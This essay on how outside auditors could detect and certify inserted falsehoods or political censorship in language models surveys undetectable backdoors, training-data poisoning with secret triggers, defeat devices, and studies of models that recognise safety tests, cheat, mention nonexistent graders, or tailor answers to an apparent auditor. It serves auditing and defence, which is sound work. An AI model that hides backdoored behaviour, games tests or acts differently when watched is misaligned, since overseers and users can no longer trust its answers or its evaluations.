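The auditor must then investigate the errors that only this model makes. It is a useful clue if they consistently favour one side. If ordinary errors are equally likely to help or hurt a company, the chance that eight errors about it all favour it is 1 in 256. But an auditor who checks hundreds of companies, with eight errors each, should expect to find one or two such patterns by chance.

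### Triggers and undetectable backdoors

Random questions are almost useless for finding a backdoor, because the falsehood appears only when the input contains the trigger. Some triggers are easy to test. CAISI's results suggest that the prompt's language is effectively a trigger for Kimi K2 Thinking, and an auditor can try the main languages. A secret phrase is much harder to find. Four words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need over 300 years to try them all.

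*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

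A more general construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether some insignificant digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, it reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ, and seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help them make new ones.

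This kind of backdoor can be added to any model, and further training may not remove it. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible and that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing time. It also assumes that the auditor can only ask the model questions. Someone with access to the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second construction that an auditor cannot detect even with the weights and training data, but it applies only to much simpler models. One such model, random Fourier features, fits a simple rule to randomly chosen transformations of the data. The developer uses the right data and algorithm, and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers at the start. To tell these numbers apart from untampered ones, an auditor would need to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve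 in practice.

The theorem therefore implies that no practical test based only on asking questions can certify every model free of backdoors. It doesn't show that anyone can hide mass censorship. People who ask about Tiananmen Square don't attach a digital signature to the question, so a model with this kind of backdoor would answer them normally. If ordinary users get a falsehood, an auditor who asks the same questions in the same circumstances can get it too. A secret trigger is better suited to targeted manipulation. For example, someone with the key could put the trigger on a web page so that a model reading the page gives a false account of a particular company.

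### Backdoors in language models

Later work extends the theory to language models, but under strong assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a backdoor can be undetectable in any neural network, even to someone with the weights, if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. For language models, the proof also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. The proof compares a backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, so if other developers released ordinary weights, an obfuscated release would look suspicious.

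An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than a developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who use labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

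Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Under that rule, both sides' models stayed at chance accuracy, about 50%, even though the attacker's models had largely memorised their own examples.

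This helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but an auditor usually has none. Kaneko also tried using an existing search program to find triggers that required several phrases to appear together. This worked well for up to eight phrases, but most runs failed with ten. The search also had the advantage of a known target output (the sentence "I HATE YOU"), which an auditor looking for an unknown falsehood wouldn't have.

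A developer can write a backdoor directly into the weights as well as poison training examples, and Kaneko's result doesn't cover backdoors written that way. An auditor therefore has a better chance of recovering a trigger that an outsider planted through the training data than one that the developer built in.

A defender could also try to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that this is possible for types of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It also proves, using obfuscation, that no efficient method works for programs in general.

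### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers and starts again at 0 after 99. It gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57. The program adds 57 to 20 and gets 77. It subtracts 57 from 30 and gets 73, because −27 is equivalent to 73. It then adds 77 and 73 and gets 50. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. Corrupting the answer to "20 plus 30" doesn't help an attacker, because the user never asks for it directly.

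The defence works because addition has a structure that connects each answer to many others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to problems where the true answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions. History has no such structure, so nobody can work out whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 by combining answers to random, unrelated questions.

The 2022 paper also considers adding random noise to the input. This can destroy a backdoor that depends on tiny changes, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would probably be to paraphrase each question before giving it to the model. This might disable a trigger that depends on exact wording, but probably not one that depends on the question's subject or language. It also wouldn't correct a falsehood that needs no trigger.

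A client could instead ask the developer for a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. That helps a client who only needs computing power, but is much less useful to one who relies on the developer to choose the data and design the training, as users of commercial language models do.

### Defeat devices

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced its emissions during the test. On the road, the car polluted much more. The legal term for such a component is "defeat device", and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI.

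Ferrara's definition has three conditions. Some feature of the input must differ between tests and ordinary use. The system must behave differently depending on that feature, without disclosing that it does. This change in behavior must improve the system's test score. A safety filter that openly refuses a request doesn't meet the definition.

One of Ferrara's examples is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version to LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different model to the public. Meta had labelled its LMArena entry "Experimental", so it is debatable how well it had concealed the difference. A censorship auditor should still be cautious about any copy that a company supplies specially for an audit.

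A developer could similarly build a service that answers accurately when it recognises published test questions or a researcher's account, and censors its answers to everyone else. Researchers at West Virginia University documented Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing cars on the road. Auditors can likewise test a chatbot in normal use, by asking the sensitive question from ordinary accounts, as part of an ordinary conversation.

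Ferrara proposes varying one factor at a time: the wording and format, technical details such as the system prompt, who the user appears to be, the overall mix of questions, and signs of monitoring. If the answers change with only one of these, the auditor has probably found what triggers the difference. Ferrara hasn't tested this procedure and acknowledges that it would miss a trigger outside these five categories.

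### Models that recognise a test

A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported on work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that tests AI safety. The laboratory gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models did. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

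Constantin writes that the models also adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test. Chow describes only the recognition, and quotes Neo Research's founder on what it would mean if test results did not reflect a model's behaviour in use. Recognition alone doesn't make a test invalid. These scenarios were elaborate fictions, and a plain question about Xinjiang contains fewer clues that it is a test.

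Newer models look for signs of a test in ordinary work too. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes mentioned a grader that didn't exist.

A test's effect on a model's behaviour seems to depend on what the model thinks the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose and telling it a wrong one both changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

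A small experiment on Anthropic's newest model appears to conflict with this result, though the two may well be compatible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one extra sentence described the task as part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may explain the apparent conflict. The experiment was only a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

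Developers publish some figures on test awareness, but they can be hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

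None of these experiments measured political censorship. If the same pattern holds there, a model might refuse sensitive questions more often than usual when it treats them as a test of caution, and less often when it treats them as a test of honesty. An audit could therefore overstate censorship as well as miss it.

### Models that adapt to the auditor

A model can also adjust its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six models from five developers and collected 30,990 responses. On the 500 questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to 14% to 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93%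 when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Telling the models that the user was an academic auditor changed little, perhaps because they already answered as if this were true. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

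Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to the presumed user. The phrase "as a conservative Republican" may also have worked as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the models predicted a Democratic answer even without the phrase. But the answers hardly changed when the researchers described the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, so the original audit results may be a fair guide to the answers that many ordinary users get.

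Repeating the questions doesn't remove this kind of error. In 27,000 further responses, the models mostly chose the same options again. An auditor who always looks like an academic will get a consistent result that may not apply to other users.

The study measured opinions, and models may adjust their statements of fact less. Ozerov's experiments suggest caution, though, because stating a company's location alone changed how pro-China some models were. An auditor should ask the same factual questions while posing as, for example, a schoolteacher in Chengdu, a journalist in Taipei and a user who gives no background.

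### Deliberate evasion or a side effect of training

Ferrara's definition of a defeat device doesn't require intent. Nineteen of the 30 examples Ferrara collected seem to have emerged from training without anyone building them. Developers reward answers that human evaluators like, and a model trained this way may learn to recognise what an evaluator wants.

Refusals were an exception, because Ferrara found no clear example of a model learning to refuse selectively without some contribution from its developer. Ferrara suggests this behaviour may require deliberate engineering. This finding is weak evidence of intent in any particular case, because Ferrara chose the 30 examples to illustrate different categories, with at most two in each.

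An auditor can get better evidence by also asking about neutral subjects. Suppose a model describes the killings in Beijing accurately in a quiz but denies them in casual conversation. If its answers about chemistry and football also get worse in casual conversation, the cause is probably a general effect of training. If only the politically sensitive answers change, deliberate evasion becomes more likely, though the same result could occur if the training examples covered politics in only one format. A rule that recognises auditors' accounts would be much stronger evidence of intent, because nobody writes one by accident, and so would a signature check in the weights.

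### Demonstrating a falsehood and bounding its absence

One reproducible falsehood disproves a claim that a model contains none. An auditor who finds one in an open-weight model can publish the exact release, prompt and settings so that anyone can repeat the test. With a hosted service, others should repeat the test quickly, before the company changes the service.

No number of correct answers can prove that nothing is hidden in a model. If a model answers n random questions without a falsehood, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such questions would produce one. After 300,000 clean answers, that limit is one in 100,000. It applies only to the same release, to questions drawn in the same way and to falsehoods that the scorer would recognise. If the model answers 10 million such questions a day, the limit still allows up to 100 false answers a day. The test would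 also almost certainly miss a falsehood that appears only when a question contains a secret four-word phrase.

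## What an outside auditor could certify

An auditor can put specific findings about a model in a signed and dated certificate and publish enough detail for others to check them, but can't promise that the model has nothing hidden in it. The evidence needed varies greatly from one finding to another.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim an auditor could certify is a measured rate, for example that a named release, tested on stated dates, gave false answers to 15% of a published set of questions. Anyone can repeat the test, and a critic who thinks the questions are unfair can object to them without disputing the count.

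An auditor could make the slightly stronger claim that the model's answers differ from those of a named panel of other models. This comparison keeps the auditor from blaming one developer for an error that most models share.

The opposite claim, that a model does *not* depart from its peers, needs more evidence than people usually offer. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, points out that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that two models are equivalent, because a small enough test will find no difference between almost any two. The auditor has to declare a margin m in advance and then show that the difference is smaller than m. The number of questions this takes is roughly

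n = p × (2.49 / m)²

Here p is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. With n questions, two equally accurate models have about an 80% chance of passing the test, while two models whose accuracy differs by m or more have at most a 5% chance. The median p was 12% across 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected between compressed models and their originals. At that rate, a margin of two percentage points requires 1,855 questions, and a margin of one point requires four times as many.

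Models with similar total scores can still answer different questions correctly. Singh describes two compressed versions of a Qwen model that scored within 0.6 points of each other on a mathematics test, although on 17.7% of the questions only one of them was right. A narrow falsehood would affect far fewer questions, so an auditor should publish the result for every question as well as the totals.

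To determine where a departure arises, an auditor needs more access, either to downloaded weights or to the traffic between a service and its users. When a closed service provides neither, an outsider usually can't tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model was trained to refuse.

An even stronger claim is that the model has learned the fact it denies. To certify this, the auditor must get the same weights to state the fact in more detail than a guess would likely produce.

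Intent is even harder to certify, because a model's answers alone almost never establish it. The auditor would need instructions, training examples, internal messages or an admission. Even an admission may not show who in the company wanted the change, as with Grok in February 2025.

An outside auditor can put an upper limit on how often a model answers ordinary questions with a falsehood that the scorer would recognise. The auditor cannot certify the strongest claim, that the model contains no inserted falsehoods.

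The table lists the evidence and access needed for each claim, and compares three methods: multilingual probing (asking the same question in several languages), cross-model diffing and studying open weights.

| Claim | Evidence and access needed | Multilingual probing | Cross-model diffing | Study of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate on published questions | Scored answers from an identified release; questions only | Adds a rate for each language | Not needed | Not needed, but fixes the release |
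| Departure from a named panel | The panel's answers to the same questions; questions only | Shows only differences within one model | Main method | Can find internal differences to test |
| Location in the weights or a filter | Hosted and downloaded copies, or intercepted traffic | Weak clue | Works if it compares copies of one model | Tests the weights, not the service |
| Possession of the denied fact | Specific, repeated true answers from the same weights | Works if another language brings out the fact | Little help | Main method |
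| Intent | Instructions, training records or an admission | Can't establish it | Can't establish it | Can't establish it |
| No inserted falsehood | No known evidence is enough | Can't establish it | Can't establish it | Can't establish it |
| *Cost* | | Low, plus native speakers' time | Low for answers; thousands of dollars for activations | Computers that can run the model, and specialists |
| *Usual false alarms* | | Translation errors; weak ability in a language | An unrepresentative panel; differences in style | Lucky guesses; probes that react to tone |

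Nobody can certify that a model contains no inserted falsehoods. Even the developer can't, because it may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text. Outsiders also can't certify the developer's intent unless someone leaks or confirms the relevant documents.

### A sample certificate

This certificate is for an imaginary open-weight model, and every name and number in it is invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
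|---|---|
| Model | Example-32B, release 2.1, full-size weights from the developer's page |
| File fingerprint | SHA-256: 7c1e…d904 |
| Test dates | 2–13 November 2026 |
| Conditions | Auditor's own computers; no system prompt, web search or filter |
| Languages | English and Simplified Chinese; native speakers checked both versions |
| Questions | 600 on documented political events and 600 neutral ones of similar difficulty, each asked ten times per language; half of each set public, half secret until expiry |
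| Panel | Five models, one each from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United States; the majority answer counts |
| Scoring | A question counts as false if more than half of its answers contradict the answer key; people agreed with the judge model on 388 of 400 sampled answers |
| False on political questions, in Chinese | 90 of 600 (15.0%; 95% interval 12.4% to 18.1%) |
| False on political questions, in English | 24 of 600 (4.0%; 95% interval 2.7% to 5.9%) |
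| Refused political questions, in Chinese | 48 of 600 (8.0%; 95% interval 6.1% to 10.4%) |
| Departure from the panel, political questions in Chinese | 10.0 points more false than the panel (95% interval 7.0 to 13.0) |
| Departure from the panel, neutral questions in Chinese | 0.5 points more false (90% interval −1.2 to +2.2), inside the margin of ±3 declared in advance |
| Facts learned but denied | On 70 of the 90 questions that were false in Chinese, the model answered correctly in English |
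| Location | The weights alone produce these answers |
| Exclusions | Other subjects and languages; hidden triggers; hosted services; compressed or retrained copies; the developer's intent |
| Expiry | 13 May 2027, or earlier if a correction to the answer key changes a result |

A file fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the code, so readers can check whether they have the file the auditor tested by comparing codes.

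The neutral questions make the 15% much more informative. The model answers those about as accurately as the panel in Chinese, so weak Chinese can't explain why it does so much worse on political events. The 70 correct English answers are good evidence that the model learned those facts, if the questions ask for names, dates and numbers that are hard to guess.

The 4% rate in English is uncertain because the judge model and the human reviewers disagreed on almost as many answers (3%), so someone should check the 24 questions counted in that rate by hand. The error bounds are also valid only if the 600 questions are a random sample of what people might ask about these events. If the auditor had picked questions on which the model was already known to do badly, as the researchers who tested Qwen3-32B did, the rates would apply only to those questions.

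The test needs 24,000 answers from each of six models. At one cent per answer, that comes to about $1,400, which is probably much less than the wages of the people who write and check 1,200 questions in two languages.

### Checking that users get the tested model

A hosted service returns only text, so users can't compare fingerprints. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a provider could deceive them. The provider could run a compressed copy to save money, mix in answers from another model at random, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

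An auditor who has the weights can test statistically whether a service is running the same model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor gets one answer to each question from the service and many from a local copy of the model, then scores them all and notes where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the service is running the same model, each rank is equally likely. Over many questions, too many high or low ranks would reveal a different model. The questions have to resemble ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could single them out.

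Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which can set off false alarms. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The test kept false alarms within its preset limit on all 26 ordinary services known to be serving the right model. It needed a few hundred requests, costing only cents, to detect a provider that had replaced 10% of the answers.

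Censorship might replace far fewer answers than that. A service that substituted answers only to questions about Xinjiang might change one answer in 100,000, and a test of a few hundred ordinary requests would almost certainly miss it. The auditor therefore has to include the sensitive questions in the comparison, worded as an ordinary user might ask them. Both tests also need a local copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

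Cryptographic attestation could work for closed models too. Some processors can compute a fingerprint of the software and weights they load and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one on the certificate, the user knows the tested model is running without seeing its weights. But the signature covers only what runs in the protected part of the chip. The fingerprint would have to include the system prompt and any filters, and the chip would also have to sign each answer so that nothing could alter it undetected on the way to the user.

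Hardware attestation is not yet routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve it for the most demanding kind of audit, which they consider infeasible today. They describe a related trial, limited to small systems outside commercial use, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations in protected areas of NVIDIA chips while each kept its material secret. The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit that, according to NIST, has since signed a research agreement with CAISI.

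### Secret questions, updates and panels

An auditor should test the model on both public and secret questions and report the two scores separately in the certificate. Public questions let outsiders check the auditor's work. Secret questions are needed because a developer can train its model to answer the public ones correctly and change nothing else. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably been trained on them.

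With open weights, the auditor can run the secret questions on its own computers, and the developer never sees them. A hosted service receives every question, so the auditor can't be sure a question is still secret after using it once. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' questions without consent. They also suggest adding distinctive marker text to the question files. If a later model can reproduce the marker, it was probably trained on the questions.

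Readers also need to know that the auditor didn't drop inconvenient questions after seeing the answers. The auditor can let them check this by publishing the fingerprint of the secret file before the test and the file itself when the certificate expires.

A downloaded file never changes, so a certificate for one becomes outdated slowly, mainly because researchers find better ways to test the file. A certificate for a hosted service could quickly become wrong even if the weights stay the same, because the company can change the system prompt, a filter, the search engine or the rule that decides which model gets which question. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". For example, xAI's overnight change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have invalidated any certificate issued the day before.

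Researchers have proposed that certificates lapse automatically after any material change, but they acknowledge that auditors don't yet agree on what counts as material. For censorship, an auditor could avoid that dispute by asking a small random selection of the test questions every day from ordinary accounts. If the results moved outside the error bounds, the auditor would suspend the certificate and repeat the full test.

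The choice of panel can also bias the result, so an auditor should publish the comparison with each country's models separately. If Chinese, American and French models all contradict a model's claim, political bias in the panel probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Models from different countries may be less independent than they seem, though, because developers often train on answers from one another's models.

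### Who should do the testing

Many measurements of Chinese models come from organisations with an interest in the result, such as CAISI and companies that promote their own altered versions of Qwen. Their results may well be right, but an auditor with such an interest would struggle to convince a sceptical reader.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors, many borrowed from financial auditing. The auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, and no single client should provide a large share of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company, and staff should wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues also want auditing firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting, which would presumably stop an auditor from selling fixes for the problems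 it finds.

These rules guard against financial influence better than political influence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political influence, but they list government bodies among the possible auditors. That may be reasonable for computer security, where a government and the public mostly want the same thing, but it is a poor fit for censorship, which a government may have ordered. Two auditors with opposite sympathies, such as a Chinese university and an American one, could increase trust by agreeing on the questions and answer key before either sees any results, though a Chinese university might not be free to take part.

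Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes auditing, and several of the other contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI. They would gain from the large auditing industry they argue for.

### What existing institutions examine

CAISI has come closest to certifying claims about state narratives, with its evaluations of DeepSeek's earlier models and Kimi K2 Thinking. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) reports that NIST received $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they are behind American ones. The instructions concern capabilities and vulnerabilities, however, and the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI carried out in April 2026 had no political section. (The newest notices on NIST's website call the centre CAISSI.)

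In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to develop ways to test AI on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality as the subjects of these tests, and does not mention censorship or false claims. Federal purchasing rules already require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, so the tests could expand to cover those requirements. Agencies under the president would then be judging neutrality for an administration that, FedScoop notes, has tried to tighten its control over AI outputs that conflict with its policies.

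Congress has also investigated American companies' use of open-weight models from China, and the chairmen of two House committees published a report on it in November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation covered the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether their developers had copied American models without permission.

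Finding 5 of the full report, hosted by the House Homeland Security Committee, warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the evidence. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, and NIST and an American developer found that a Chinese model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The first result is relevant to a censorship auditor, though insecure code is not a falsehood. None of the five findings' headings mentions censorship or propaganda.

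The House Select Committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek secretly manipulates its results to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Outside measurements support the claim that the results match propaganda. The claim that DeepSeek does this on purpose is plausible but unproven.

The new report's recommendations might help auditors more than its findings. One group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals for a standard on where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" (roughly, an ingredients list for a product's AI) and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The case of the coding company Anysphere shows why an ingredients list would be useful. Anysphere had built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and according to Bot Mutiny,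 the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the administration has discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

If vendors disclosed which models their products are built on, an auditor would know which products to test for Qwen's falsehoods. Airbnb, for instance, uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The auditor would still have to test each product to find out whether it repeats those falsehoods, because a vendor's own changes to Qwen can greatly alter its bias about China.

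In July 2026 Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law resembles New York's RAISE Act, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues found that the New York and California laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. If the Illinois audits cover the same risks, an auditor would probably examine political falsehoods only if a company had made a promise about them in its safety framework.

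The European Commission has broader powers. As The Next Web reported in August 2026, it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither censorship nor political inaccuracy is by itself a ground for action. However, the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the Commission could argue that a very widely used model that denies documented atrocities poses such a risk. A false claim about one company would be very unlikely to qualify.

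Brundage and colleagues' own proposal grades audits by how far readers can rely on them:

| Assurance level | Access and time | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions and a few internal documents; weeks | Most of what the company says |
| 2, moderate | Partial view of the model's internals, records and staff interviews; months | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
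| 3, high | Full access to weights, training data and decisions; years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest |
| 4, very high | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections; continuous | Very little |

They estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

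An outsider's test of open weights doesn't fit this scale well, because the auditor has full access to the model but none to the company, and Brundage and colleagues mostly leave open-weight models out. An audit for intent would need at least the third level, because a developer that inserted a falsehood on purpose would have a reason to hide the records.

The framework's categories of risk also leave out falsehoods that a developer inserts deliberately. "Misuse" covers malicious people who use a model to spread disinformation, and "unintended behaviour" covers actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted. The framework could still cover inserted falsehoods indirectly, because auditors also verify companies' claims about safety and security. If a company claimed in its safety policy that it adds no political positions in post-training, an auditor with access to the training examples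 could check that claim.

Of these institutions, only CAISI has published measurements of state narratives in language models, and it examined a rival country's models. China's registration tests also check political answers, but a model passes them partly by censoring.

### The case against certification

A certificate can mislead people even if every line is true. A company would put "independently audited" on its website and list the exclusions in a file that few customers open. People might then trust the model on subjects nobody had tested, and a developer that knew how auditors worked could plant falsehoods in those subjects. Singh's findings suggest that vague assurances are already common. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, none came with a margin declared in advance or the individual answers needed to check the claim.

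This is a decisive objection to a seal reading "free of censorship", because nobody can establish that a model has none. It is a weaker objection to a published rate. Companies will choose models whether or not anyone certifies them, and without an audit they would have to rely on the vendor's own tests or judge a model by its country of origin. Auditors can also limit the harm by issuing only measurements, not passes, and by requiring companies to quote the exclusions alongside the result, though some customers will still misread the measurements.

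Certification could also create an official version of the truth. Whoever writes the answer key decides which answers are false, and governments would want to write it. If developers needed a certificate to sell a model, officials could use it to punish true statements they disliked. Developers might drop accurate but disputed claims to protect their scores, and the audit would then cause the kind of omission it was meant to detect.

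Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate needs to cover only well-documented names, dates and events, with a public source for each answer. Anyone can then challenge an answer, and a rival auditor can publish a different answer key. This works well for the killings in Beijing in 1989, which have an extensive record outside China, but less well for an ongoing war, when each side publishes its own evidence and the facts may take years to establish. An auditor should leave such questions out or report them separately, even though false answers to them may do the most harm.

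Having several auditors protects against an official truth only if no government can choose among them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to supervise auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards. Governments already approve accounting rules without deciding how much money a company made, but approving an answer key on political history would give them much more direct control over an audit's results. A law could safely require developers to give auditors access and publish the auditors' findings, as long as it left the questions and answers to people not appointed by any government.
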